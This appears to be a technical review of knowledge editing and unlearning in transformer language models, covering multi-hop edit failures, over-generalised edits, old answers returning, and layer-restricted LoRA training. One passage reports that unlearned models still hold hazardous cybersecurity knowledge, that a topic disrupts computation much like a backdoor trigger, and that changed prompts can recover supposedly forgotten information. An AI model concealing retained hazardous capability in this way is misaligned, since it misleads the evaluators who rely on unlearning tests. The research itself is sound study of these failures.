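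| Edited layers | First fact: direct | First fact: two-hop | Second fact: direct | Second fact: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Moving a single-layer edit deeper hurts on two-hop questions when the edited fact comes first but helps when it comes second. The improvement occurs even though deeper edits do much worse on direct questions. Still, even the best single layer reaches only 10.0%. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, which the two-hop question doesn't contain, so choosing the right depth solves only part of the problem.

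The rise to 39.8% with six edits is weak evidence of better reasoning, because each edit was already strong enough to change the answer alone, and together they pushed the model toward the new object almost regardless of the question. On CounterFact, the neighbourhood score fell from 76.3 with an edit at layer 5 to 17.0 with all six, and the generated text became repetitive. When the edited fact comes second, its new object is also the correct final answer, so a model can score well by overusing that object, without any reasoning. When the edited fact comes first, overusing its new object doesn't help, and accuracy was lower with six edits than with one at layer 5.

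### Tests on newer models

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) selects layers to edit by scoring individual neurons. It identifies "value neurons", which directly raise the answer's score, and "query neurons", which activate value neurons in later layers, and then edits the layers where each kind matters most. In GPT-J, disabling the top 100 query neurons in layers 16 and 18 reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46.2% and 61.9%, respectively.

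On MQuAKE questions that the unedited models could answer, average accuracy rose from 37.0% with PMET to 46.5% with ACE in GPT-J, and from 20.8% to 58.2% in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Edits to both value and query layers contributed to the Qwen3-8B result. Accuracy fell to 34.7% without the edits to the two most important value layers, and to 45.3% without the edits to the three most important query layers.

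The comparison does not include IFMET, however, and ACE did not always score highest. On GPT-J questions with one edited fact, it scored 45.3%, compared with 49.3% for PMET and 64.3% for MEMIT. The layer numbers for GPT-J are also unreliable. Yang and colleagues place the value layers at 28–30 in their analysis and 26–28 in their settings, but GPT-J has only 28 layers. Their main evaluation also had the models write out their reasoning, so it doesn't isolate what happens when the linking entity stays unnamed.

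*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found the opposite pattern from the PMET experiments. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on new facts, using LoRA in both attention and MLP layers. The models answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the new fact came last, but only about 30% when an unedited fact followed it.

The difference in method may explain part of the reversal. PMET changed only early layers, while fine-tuning could also put the new object into late layers, where Feng and colleagues found second-step facts need to be. But the models may also have repeated the trained word too readily. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 42% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation.

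Shi examined the hidden state at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" to explain the failures when the new fact comes first. If training has changed her country to Japan, then by layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the state should resemble the model's state after reading "Japan". The state was closer to that of the new entity than to that of the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before training.

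In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% across several training methods when that state was replaced with the one the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still works in many of these cases, but it receives the wrong subject.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a training penalty that pulls the state toward the one for the new entity. The penalty applies at the layer where the second lookup finishes using the implicit subject, and training needs no two-hop questions. LEGIBLE raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 30% to 71%, above the unedited model's 54% on the same chains with its original facts. Accuracy with LEGIBLE was 62% in Llama-3-8B and 63% in Qwen3-8B.

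### Shortcuts, relations and written steps

A model might also answer without a second lookup. If it has memorised a direct link from the Picasso question to "Madrid", editing the stored fact about Spain's capital at every depth could leave that link intact. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by removing questions that a model could answer from partial clues, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter removed about 10–14% of their questions, depending on the model. It can't detect a direct link from the complete question to the answer, the kind of shortcut Wang and colleagues think their small models used before they generalised.

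Shortcuts can't explain everything, though. Feng and colleagues experimented with invented people, about whom the models had no memorised consequences. When Shi put the old entity's state back into models trained with LEGIBLE, accuracy on the new two-hop answers fell from 51–53% to 12–31%, so the models' answers depended on the implicit subject.

The useful depth may also vary with the relation. When Yang and colleagues ranked GPT-J's MLP layers on direct questions, the top layers were 7–10 for authors but 20, 24 and 16 for nationality. A fixed deep range, such as IFMET's layers 16–20, might therefore suit some facts better than others. But their rankings for languages and sports teams are identical for both attention and MLP layers, which would be a surprising coincidence, so the differences between relations need confirmation.

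Writing out the intermediate steps should make a deep edit less important. Once the model has written "Picasso is a citizen of Spain", early layers can process the name "Spain" again. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. In the experiments with PMET, however, written reasoning raised the share of new answers only from 6.5% to 11.9% when the edit was near the end of the chain, and GPT-J still gave the old answer to 43.2% of those questions.

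A missing deep edit doesn't easily explain that result. GPT-J may have skipped the step that names Spain, or the extra text may have changed the key enough for the shallow edit to fail. Comparing answers that followed an explicit mention of Spain with those that didn't would help distinguish between these explanations.

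## How later layers can misapply or undo an edit

An edit can also fail on questions that name the subject and need only one lookup. The layers after the edited one keep their old weights and may apply the new fact to unrelated questions, or bring back the old answer when the context changes. Engineers who try to remove a fact face a related problem, because a model can stop giving an answer that is still stored in its weights.

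### One key for every question about a subject

GPT-2 XL completes "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "FC Barcelona". After a ROME edit that changes Messi's native language to Chinese, it answers "Shanghai Shenhua". In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this over-generalising and attribute it to the position of the edit.

The prompts about Messi's language and his club are identical up to the end of his name, so the edited layer computes the same key there and adds the same vector in both. The matrix C, which protects other keys from a ROME edit, can't separate two questions that share one key. The keys can differ only if the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". When the key is shared, the added vector's effect on the answer depends on later layers. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that extract an attribute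 of the subject whether or not it is relevant to the prompt, which is one way an edit to Messi's language could affect the answer about his club.

Some of this spread is desirable. After ROME edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. The change to Messi's club is unwanted, but both effects follow from a vector that is present whenever the model processes the edited subject's name.

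To measure the unwanted part, Liu and colleagues added unrelated facts about each edited subject to CounterFact and checked whether the edited model still gave the original answers a higher probability than the new object. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, it did so only 41.1% of the time. This score may understate the problem, because a model can pass the test and still answer wrongly. For example, it can give "FC Barcelona" a higher probability than the newly installed "Chinese" when its actual answer is "Shanghai Shenhua".

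### When the model works out the relation

To find out when a model processes the relation, Liu and colleagues ran causal tracing with the noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's name. They restored individual MLP and attention outputs across 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, the average effect was 2.23 percentage points at the last relation token and at most 0.06 at any other position. The MLP effects at the last relation token ranged from the early layers to the middle-to-late ones.

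The contrast between positions is weaker evidence than it looks because the last relation token in these prompts is also the final position, where anything a layer adds can directly affect the next word.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 200 possible attributes for each relation from Wikidata, then applied the logit lens at the last relation token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until layer 36 of 48 and levelled off. Removing MLP outputs at that position reduced the share much more than removing attention outputs did. ROME edits layer 18, about halfway through this process, at a position that has no access to the relation.

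The data don't fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model extracts the answer from the attributes it has gathered for the relation. The list of attributes includes the right answer for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, and the answer's rank improves through the layers along with the share of listed tokens. But a model that is close to answering "Germany" would also rank other countries highly, even if it got the answer from the subject's hidden state. The additive account of Chughtai and colleagues fits these results equally well.

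### Moving the edit to the end of the question

Liu and colleagues' method, RETS, takes its key from the last relation token. It edits layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. At that token and layer, the hidden state can reflect both Messi and the request for a language, so questions about his language and his club produce different keys.

This creates a new problem, since the same question about another player now produces a similar key. RETS therefore collects keys from the same question about other subjects, puts them in a matrix Kₚ, and replaces C in ROME's formula with C + KₚKₚᵀ. For any other key q, the share of the edit's change that reaches q is

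s(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

with C standing for whichever matrix the method uses. Suppose keys have one entry for the relation and one for the subject. The edited question has the key k = (0.8, 0.6), the same question about someone else has (1, 0), and another question about Messi has (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, 80% of the change reaches the other person and 60% reaches Messi's other fact. Adding nine copies of (1, 0) to the protected keys reduces the first share to 19% but raises the second to 142%. Protecting other subjects can thus push the edit back onto the subject's other relations.

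The measured scores show the same trade-off. "Other relations" is the new score for unrelated facts about the edited subject, and "consistency" compares generated text about the subject with text about things that really have the new property:

| Model and method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Other relations | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 626.8 | 34.7 |
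| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 | 42.0 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 | 32.6 |
| RETS without Kₚ | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 621.7 | 29.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 620.5 | 42.7 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 542.4 | 29.2 |
| RETS without Kₚ | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 | 618.1 | 34.9 |

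RETS gains about 35 points on other relations but loses about 25 on paraphrases and 7 to 14 on neighbouring subjects. Its average over the first four scores is slightly higher than ROME's in GPT-2 XL and slightly lower in GPT-J. In Llama-2-7B, the score for other relations rose from 53.6 to 83.1, while the paraphrase score fell from 93.4 to 74.6.

Protecting other subjects causes most of the loss in fluency, since fluency stays close to normal without that protection. More importantly, consistency scores are no better after a RETS edit than before it, meaning that what the model writes about the subject reflects the new fact no better than it did before. RETS changes the answer to one kind of question, whereas ROME changes what the model retrieves about the subject in general.

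An edited model can score high on other relations and still fail to apply the new fact correctly. In GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning scored 89.1 on other relations, higher than RETS, but its edits carried over to only 47.4% of paraphrases.

The over-generalising error shows only that later layers use the edited vector much as they use any other information about Messi. It doesn't require a second stored copy of anything, since "Shanghai Shenhua" was never the model's answer for his club.

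### The old answer returns

An edited model can also give the new answer to the edit's own prompt but return to the original answer when other text comes before that prompt. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ROME changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in the 32-layer LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it answers Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

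Xie and colleagues call this superficial editing and tested three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, and a question like the one about Biden. With ROME, the old answer returned in 55%, 62% and 38% of the tests, respectively. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 73%, 68% and 35%. Both methods scored 100% on the original prompts. These rates don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing.

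To trace how the added text brought back the old answer, researchers ran each edited model with and without that text. They then copied hidden states from the run with the longer prompt into the run with the shorter one, one layer and position at a time. Copying early-layer states at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely. Copying later-layer states at the final position made the old answer more likely than the new one.

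The added text seems to weaken the edit at the name without restoring the old fact. In about layers 5 to 15, the logit lens gave the new answer a lower probability than it did without the added text, but the new answer still ranked above the old one in the early layers. This may be because a question about Joe Biden changes the key more than the short random texts that ROME averages over do, so the edited layer returns less of the new value.

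### Late heads that promote the old answer

The old answer overtakes the new one at the final position. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the input and output of each component there. They found that the old answer's probability was lower after the MLP layers than before them, but rose across some late attention layers, including layer 27 in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. When they set the outputs of selected attention layers to zero, copying states from the longer prompt no longer made the old answer overtake the new one.

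They then looked for the responsible heads by applying the logit lens to each head's output separately. They selected the heads whose output alone gave the old answer a probability above 10%, set those outputs to zero, and ran the models on the longer prompts again:

| Model | Editing method | Probability of old answer | Probability of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
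| | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The heads clearly contribute, but the old answer remains ahead in every row, so other components must also support it. Self-repair may hide part of the heads' effect.

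To see what the heads add, Xie and colleagues broke up each head's output matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The left singular vectors uᵢ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. For an input x, the head adds the sum of λᵢuᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx. Xie and colleagues set each λᵢ to zero in turn and measured how much the old answer's probability in the logit lens fell. They kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect, roughly 6 or 13 of a head's 128 directions in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

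For one head in layer 27, the top 5% of directions alone put the old answer among the five highest-ranked tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 6% for a head in layer 23. The new answer rarely appeared, partly because Xie and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the old answer.

Removing the directions while the model runs is a better test. Across the three models and two editing methods, removing the top 5% lowered the old answer's probability by 4.6 to 8.8 points and raised the new answer's by 3.3 to 5.1. Removing the top 10% lowered the old answer's probability by 8.2 to 13.2 points and raised the new answer's by 5.3 to 7.5.

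### Copied from the prompt or recalled from the weights

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and directions encode the original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text supply the old answer, so a late head could copy "Joe Biden" to the final position, as GPT-2 copied "plasma" from earlier in its text. The model would then not need a second copy of the fact in its weights. A head that copies whatever name it attends to would also pass the tests with singular vectors, because the coefficients λᵢ depend on the input.

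Naming someone else in the added text would help to show whether the heads copy the name from that text or retrieve it from the weights. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the same heads promote Merkel, they would be copying, but if they still promoted Biden, the name would be coming from the weights. Another test would be to block attention from later positions to the added text, since any old answer that survived would have to come from the weights.

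Multi-hop failures are better evidence that a fact is stored twice. The question about the capital of Picasso's country doesn't contain "Madrid", so the answer must come from the weights, though it could come from a memorised shortcut instead of a second copy of the fact. Superficial editing may involve recall as well as copying, but the experiments on it show only that late attention still promotes the old answer after an edit in earlier layers.

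### Suppressing an answer or disrupting its lookup

Unlearning aims to make a model forget a fact without giving it a new one. Suppose a model retrieves "basketball" at the end of an athlete's name, and attention in later layers carries it to the final position. Training could disrupt the retrieval, or leave it intact and block the steps that turn it into an answer. Either change would pass a test that repeats the training prompt. But if "basketball" is still in the residual stream, a question in another format may elicit it through a different mechanism.

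Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared the two approaches in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mostly by replacing facts with false ones. They fine-tuned selected parts of each model and gave the main selection methods the same number of weights to change. One method selected MLP layers that seemed to look up the facts. Others, such as causal tracing, selected parts by their measured effects on the final output. They also fine-tuned randomly selected parts and the whole model.

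They identified the lookup layers in two ways:

- **Sports.** For 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes to recover each athlete's sport from the hidden states. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.
- **CounterFact.** These answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. Guo and colleagues first found the components that directly affect the scores of the right and wrong answers, then chose the MLP layers with the strongest effect through those components.

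In the most informative task, models were trained to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, only the edits to lookup layers carried over meaningfully. Models with those edits chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited elsewhere.

They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half to see whether it could relearn the facts. Models edited in the places chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Since the retraining covered different athletes from the test, much of the old information must have survived the tracing-based edits.

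Probes gave similar results. After tracing-based edits, probes could still recover the athletes' true sports almost perfectly from early layers. They were least able to do so after edits to the lookup layers. This is partly built into the design, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests are more independent.

Resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the old fact is gone, since a strong new answer might keep overriding it. The evidence for the relearning advantage also comes from only one task. CounterFact edits to lookup layers held up best on multiple-choice questions and rewordings, but those facts were too hard to relearn after any edit, whichever layers it changed. When Guo and colleagues edited every player of one sport to be a golfer, the choice of layers made little difference. Relearning wasn't a useful test there,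 because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can reasonably guess the rest.

These results qualify the findings of Hase and colleagues without contradicting them. Choosing components by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. The improvement came instead from localising the step that retrieves the fact, and it appeared mainly when the question changed.

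### More precise targets for removal

Selecting whole layers is a crude way to target one subject, because the same weights are used for many others. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which splits MLP vectors into interpretable features, finds those linked to a concept and removes them from the weights. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7%. That was only modestly better than the leading alternatives, but PISCES was also up to 38% more robust and up to 31% better at sparing other knowledge. This supports the idea that precise targeting helps, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

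Some of what a model needs to recover a fact may be in the embedding layer, which comes before every MLP layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva argue that removal often fails partly because existing methods ignore this layer. Their addition, EMBER, also edits the embeddings, and it made removal more effective and relearning harder. The embeddings could help a model recover a fact by storing it, as in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, where a subject's embedding held its attributes. In pretrained models, though, the embeddings may help build the key rather than hold the fact.

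### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Shone and Dunlap found evidence in both the models' answers and their neurons that most unlearning methods hide hazardous knowledge. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a standard multiple-choice test about cybersecurity. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can therefore score low because it fails to select the right option, even though it still has the information needed to recognise it.

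The report describes two ways of hiding an answer. In some models, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and processing near the output then suppresses it. In others, text about the forbidden topic disrupts the model's computation, much as a trigger phrase activates a backdoor. The methods that look most successful on the standard test mostly work in this second way, so changes elsewhere in the model, not just near the output, can also leave knowledge in place.

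If an answer forms normally and later processing suppresses it, the original lookup still works. A topic-dependent disturbance can also leave the stored associations unchanged. Neither mechanism therefore implies that the model stored the knowledge twice.

Xie and colleagues found signs that later layers are involved in unlearning too. In LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct models that had failed to forget their targets, removing the top 5% of the selected attention directions lowered the average probability of the old answer from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%. Late attention thus helps produce old answers that unlearning failed to remove, but this doesn't show whether the fact is stored in those heads or in earlier layers.

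The choice of test also matters for other material. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that they had not.

凤凰网 reports that in Shone and Dunlap's companion experiments on ordinary facts, disrupting recall of 15 of the 18 test facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they disabled the neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining components still supported an answer of the right kind, so the model gave a plausible wrong name rather than no name at all.

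## What changes when training is confined to early, middle or late layers

ROME writes one fact into one matrix, at a layer the engineer chooses. Ordinary training changes every unfrozen layer, so freezing all but a few is another way to find out what each depth can learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did this for five kinds of learning. For facts, training late layers worked better than training early ones, which seems to conflict with ROME's focus on early and middle layers.

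### Five things to learn

Ramnauth and Scassellati used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and trained it with LoRA. They added LoRA's small matrices either to all 32 layers or to a block of eight neighbouring layers in the early, middle or late part of the model. For each kind of learning, they made up 25 items like these:

- **New words.** "Daxel" means bird.
- **Facts.** The capital of Norvessa is Lumo.
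- **Behavioural rules.** If a request for an email names no recipient, ask for one.
- **Causal rules.** Opening Valve A activates cooling and lowers the temperature.
- **Procedures.** A device is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

The model trained on eight or ten examples per item and then answered new questions of three types. Acquisition is its accuracy on direct and reworded questions about the item. Transfer is its accuracy on questions that apply the item less directly, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" Restraint, which Ramnauth and Scassellati call boundedness, is its accuracy where the learned response would be wrong. For example, the answer to "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?" is "no". The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs:

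| Learning | Measure | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Acquisition | 99.7 | 97.2 | 86.4 | 76.3 |
| | Transfer | 84.9 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 55.0 |
| | Restraint | 39.7 | 68.0 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Facts | Acquisition | 89.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| | Transfer | 82.0 | 20.4 | 35.3 | 63.1 |
| | Restraint | 33.3 | 37.6 | 46.9 | 57.1 |
| Behavioural rules | Acquisition | 94.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
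| | Transfer | 94.2 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 87.6 |
| | Restraint | 89.6 | 73.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| Causal rules | Acquisition | 100.0 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| | Transfer | 80.2 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 58.7 |
| | Restraint | 50.0 | 28.4 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| Procedures | Acquisition | 82.7 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| | Transfer | 68.7 | 33.8 | 62.4 | 58.7 |
| | Restraint | 75.1 | 44.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 |

Facts were the hardest to confine to one part of the model. Training only the late block worked best of the three, but it reached 52.1% acquisition, compared with 89.6% when all layers were trained. The early block learned very little that transferred. It scored 20.4%, about five points above the untrained model's 15.3%, which presumably reflects answers that can be guessed.

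The example question for the facts restraint score is about the trained fact itself, whereas an edit's neighbourhood score comes from questions about other subjects. The untrained model scored 99.3% on restraint because it had not learned a capital that it could wrongly apply. Every kind of training lowered that score, and training all layers lowered it most.

For behavioural rules, training only the late layers taught the action almost as well as training the whole model, but the late-trained model often asked for a recipient when the request already named one. The middle-trained model was 21.6 points better at holding back when no action was needed. Some of that gap could reflect a tendency to hold back too often. The middle-trained model failed to act in 9.3% of the cases that called for action, compared with 4.2% for the late-trained model. This 5.1-point difference is too small to explain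 most of the gap, and it is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.4 points.

Models learned new words best when training was confined to the early block, but transfer was the worst of the three blocks. If an early layer made "daxel" resemble "bird" and left the rest to the layers above, transfer should have been good. The format of the questions may partly explain the poor result, because some of the transfer questions need a yes or no, and even the fully trained model did worse on these than on naming the concept.

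Training only the middle block transferred causal rules and procedures best. Training only the late block produced high restraint on procedures, partly because the model labeled procedures incomplete too often, including 21% of the reworded descriptions of completed ones.

### More weights or more depths

Training all layers also means training more weights. The matrix that LoRA adds is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, the rank, determines how many weights it has. The rank was 8 in every trained layer, so the all-layer version had four times as many new weights as a block. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore raised the rank of the blocks to 32 and, separately, lowered the rank of the all-layer version to 2. For facts, the results were:

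| Trained layers | Rank | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early block | 8 | 32.4 | 20.4 |
| Early block | 32 | 35.3 | 18.9 |
| Late block | 8 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| Late block | 32 | 50.1 | 62.4 |
| All layers | 2 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| All layers | 8 | 89.6 | 82.0 |

Quadrupling the number of trainable weights in the late block didn't improve its results, and the all-layer version did almost as well with a quarter of its trainable weights. The advantage of training all layers must therefore come from changing the model at more depths, which fits the evidence that recalling a fact depends on several layers.

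A different set of eight layers may also work better than eight neighbouring ones. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA on a selected subset of layers in Qwen3-8B performed nearly as well as LoRA on all of them, although the comparison tested general fine-tuning, not teaching the model new facts.

The control with the smaller all-layer version also included blocks of the original size and rank, so it repeats the main experiment. Acquisition and transfer scores for facts were within about four points of the originals. The results for new words were much less stable. The early block's transfer rose from 40.6% to 64.2%, and its restraint fell from 68.0% to 46.4%, below that of the all-layer version. With only three runs per condition, the evidence that the early block shows restraint with new words is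 weak.

### The same test in five models

Training the late block transferred facts better than training the early one in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested. The advantage was 63.3 percentage points in OLMo-2-7B, 48.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 39.8 in Mistral-7B, 37.8 in Qwen2.5-14B and 7.8 in Gemma-2-9B. The middle block's advantage in restraint with behavioural rules also held in all five models, at 10 to 25 points.

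Results for new words were less consistent. Four models learned them better when training was confined to the early block, but Qwen2.5-14B learned them better in the late block, by 47.7 points. Across all five kinds of learning, the choice of model explained more of the variation in the depth profiles (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%).

Some of these differences may reflect how much training each model received. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the number of training examples using Llama, then used the same number for every model. Gemma reached only 16.0% transfer with ten examples per causal rule, even when they trained all its layers, but it reached 57.3% with 24 examples. Too little training can therefore make a model seem to learn better at one depth than at others.

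The experiments used invented items and trained only with LoRA. They didn't separate attention from the MLP layers, so they can't show which part of a late layer learned that Lumo is the capital.

### Raising a word or changing what follows from it

A model could pass the transfer test by producing "Lumo" whenever a question mentions Norvessa and its government, without connecting Lumo to anything else it has learned about capitals.

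Late layers are well placed to make this kind of change. Adding a vector that points along the unembedding row for "Paris" just before the readout directly raises the score of "Paris". But a vector added after the layers that would have used Paris to work out the country or the river can't affect what those layers compute for that token.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, compared this surface write with a deeper one in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. He had trained the model so that most of its units respond to recognisable patterns. The test has four steps:

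1. Put a genuine mention of France before a prompt, and record the probabilities of every possible next word.
2. Remove the mention and add a vector for France to the hidden state instead.
3. Record the new probabilities.
4. Measure how far they are from the first set, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

One vector was the model's embedding of the word. The other was specific to the layer, and Oskin computed it by averaging the layer's hidden states over texts that contained the concept and subtracting the average over matched texts that did not.

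| Vector added | Divergence for "France" | Divergence for "ocean" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Specific to the layer | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Raw word vector, added late | 13–30 | 13–30 |

The layer-specific vector removed a little under half of the difference between the original prompt and one that actually mentioned the concept. It also raised the probability of associated words such as "Paris", "French" and "Atlantic", while the raw vector mainly raised that of the concept word itself. A divergence of 13 or more means that the model gave almost no probability to words that an actual mention would have made likely.

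The experiment covers two concepts in one small model. It also changes several things at once, since the raw vectors were added late and the layer-specific ones at a middle layer. A smaller raw vector might have done much less damage. The results support a distinction between making a word more likely and making the model continue as if the concept were present, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to depth alone.

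Earlier editing results fit the distinction. In tests by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, the "knowledge neurons" method of Dai and colleagues, which adds scaled word embeddings to MLP weights, raised the rewrite score only slightly, while ROME, which searches for the vector it adds, nearly always worked. The two methods also change different neurons, so the choice of vector may not be the only reason for the gap. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* similarly attributes the weaker generalisation of edits in Gemma3's last three layers to the edits' superficial effect, but does not test this explanation separately.

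Training a late block can produce any vector that lowers the loss, not only raw word vectors, and in Llama the block has up to eight layers in which to use that vector. Its 63.1% transfer may therefore come from a surface write or a deeper one, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How large a late write has to be

The size of a vector matters as well as its direction, because the length, or norm, of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the layers. At that rate, the stream is about 3.7 times as long at layer 40 as at layer 10. A vector a tenth as long as the stream at layer 10 would be less than 3% as long as the stream at layer 40.

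*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, across the layers it analysed, the length of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (11% per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (8% per layer) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (33% per layer). The rate for Qwen can't hold throughout the model, since 33% growth in each of its 36 layers would make the stream more than 20,000 times as long.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason for growth. Suppose each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. On average, the vectors are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

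|h|² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

After L layers, the stream is then about √L long. After 36 layers its length is about 6, and the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. If every layer writes more than the one before, the stream grows faster still. A perpendicular addition must be about 30% as long as the stream to make it 4.5% longer.

Real additions are not independent. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in many models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the typical angle between a layer's addition and the existing stream changes abruptly about halfway through the model. The √L calculation therefore gives a rough scale for the problem but doesn't predict the result for a particular layer.

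Length matters because each layer, and finally the readout, rescales the stream before using it, so a vector of fixed length has less influence when the stream it is added to is longer. In GPT-2 XL, a vector added at layer 40 would have to be about 3.7 times as long as one added at layer 10 to have the same direct effect. But a very large vector leaves everything else in the stream with too little influence, as happened with thousands of MEMIT edits.

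A vector added by an early layer also becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as later layers add to it, but more layers can process it. If those layers detect the new information and add related facts, its influence can grow even as the vector's share declines.

ROME and ordinary training both set the size of a write by measuring its effect on the answer after all the later rescaling, so they can produce a longer vector where one is needed. Limits on weight changes might make this harder in late layers, but their effect is difficult to predict. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the larger late outputs probably come from scaling factors applied to each layer's input, which would also magnify a small weight change.

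The residual stream doesn't have to grow for a transformer to work. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a design that adds each update at right angles to the stream and controls its size. In one comparison, this made the stream about 120 times shorter than in the standard design. Layers in such a model mainly rotate the stream instead of lengthening it, so a late edit should need less extra length. This prediction is based on the design and doesn't come from experiments that edited such models.

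### Why ROME's best layers are earlier

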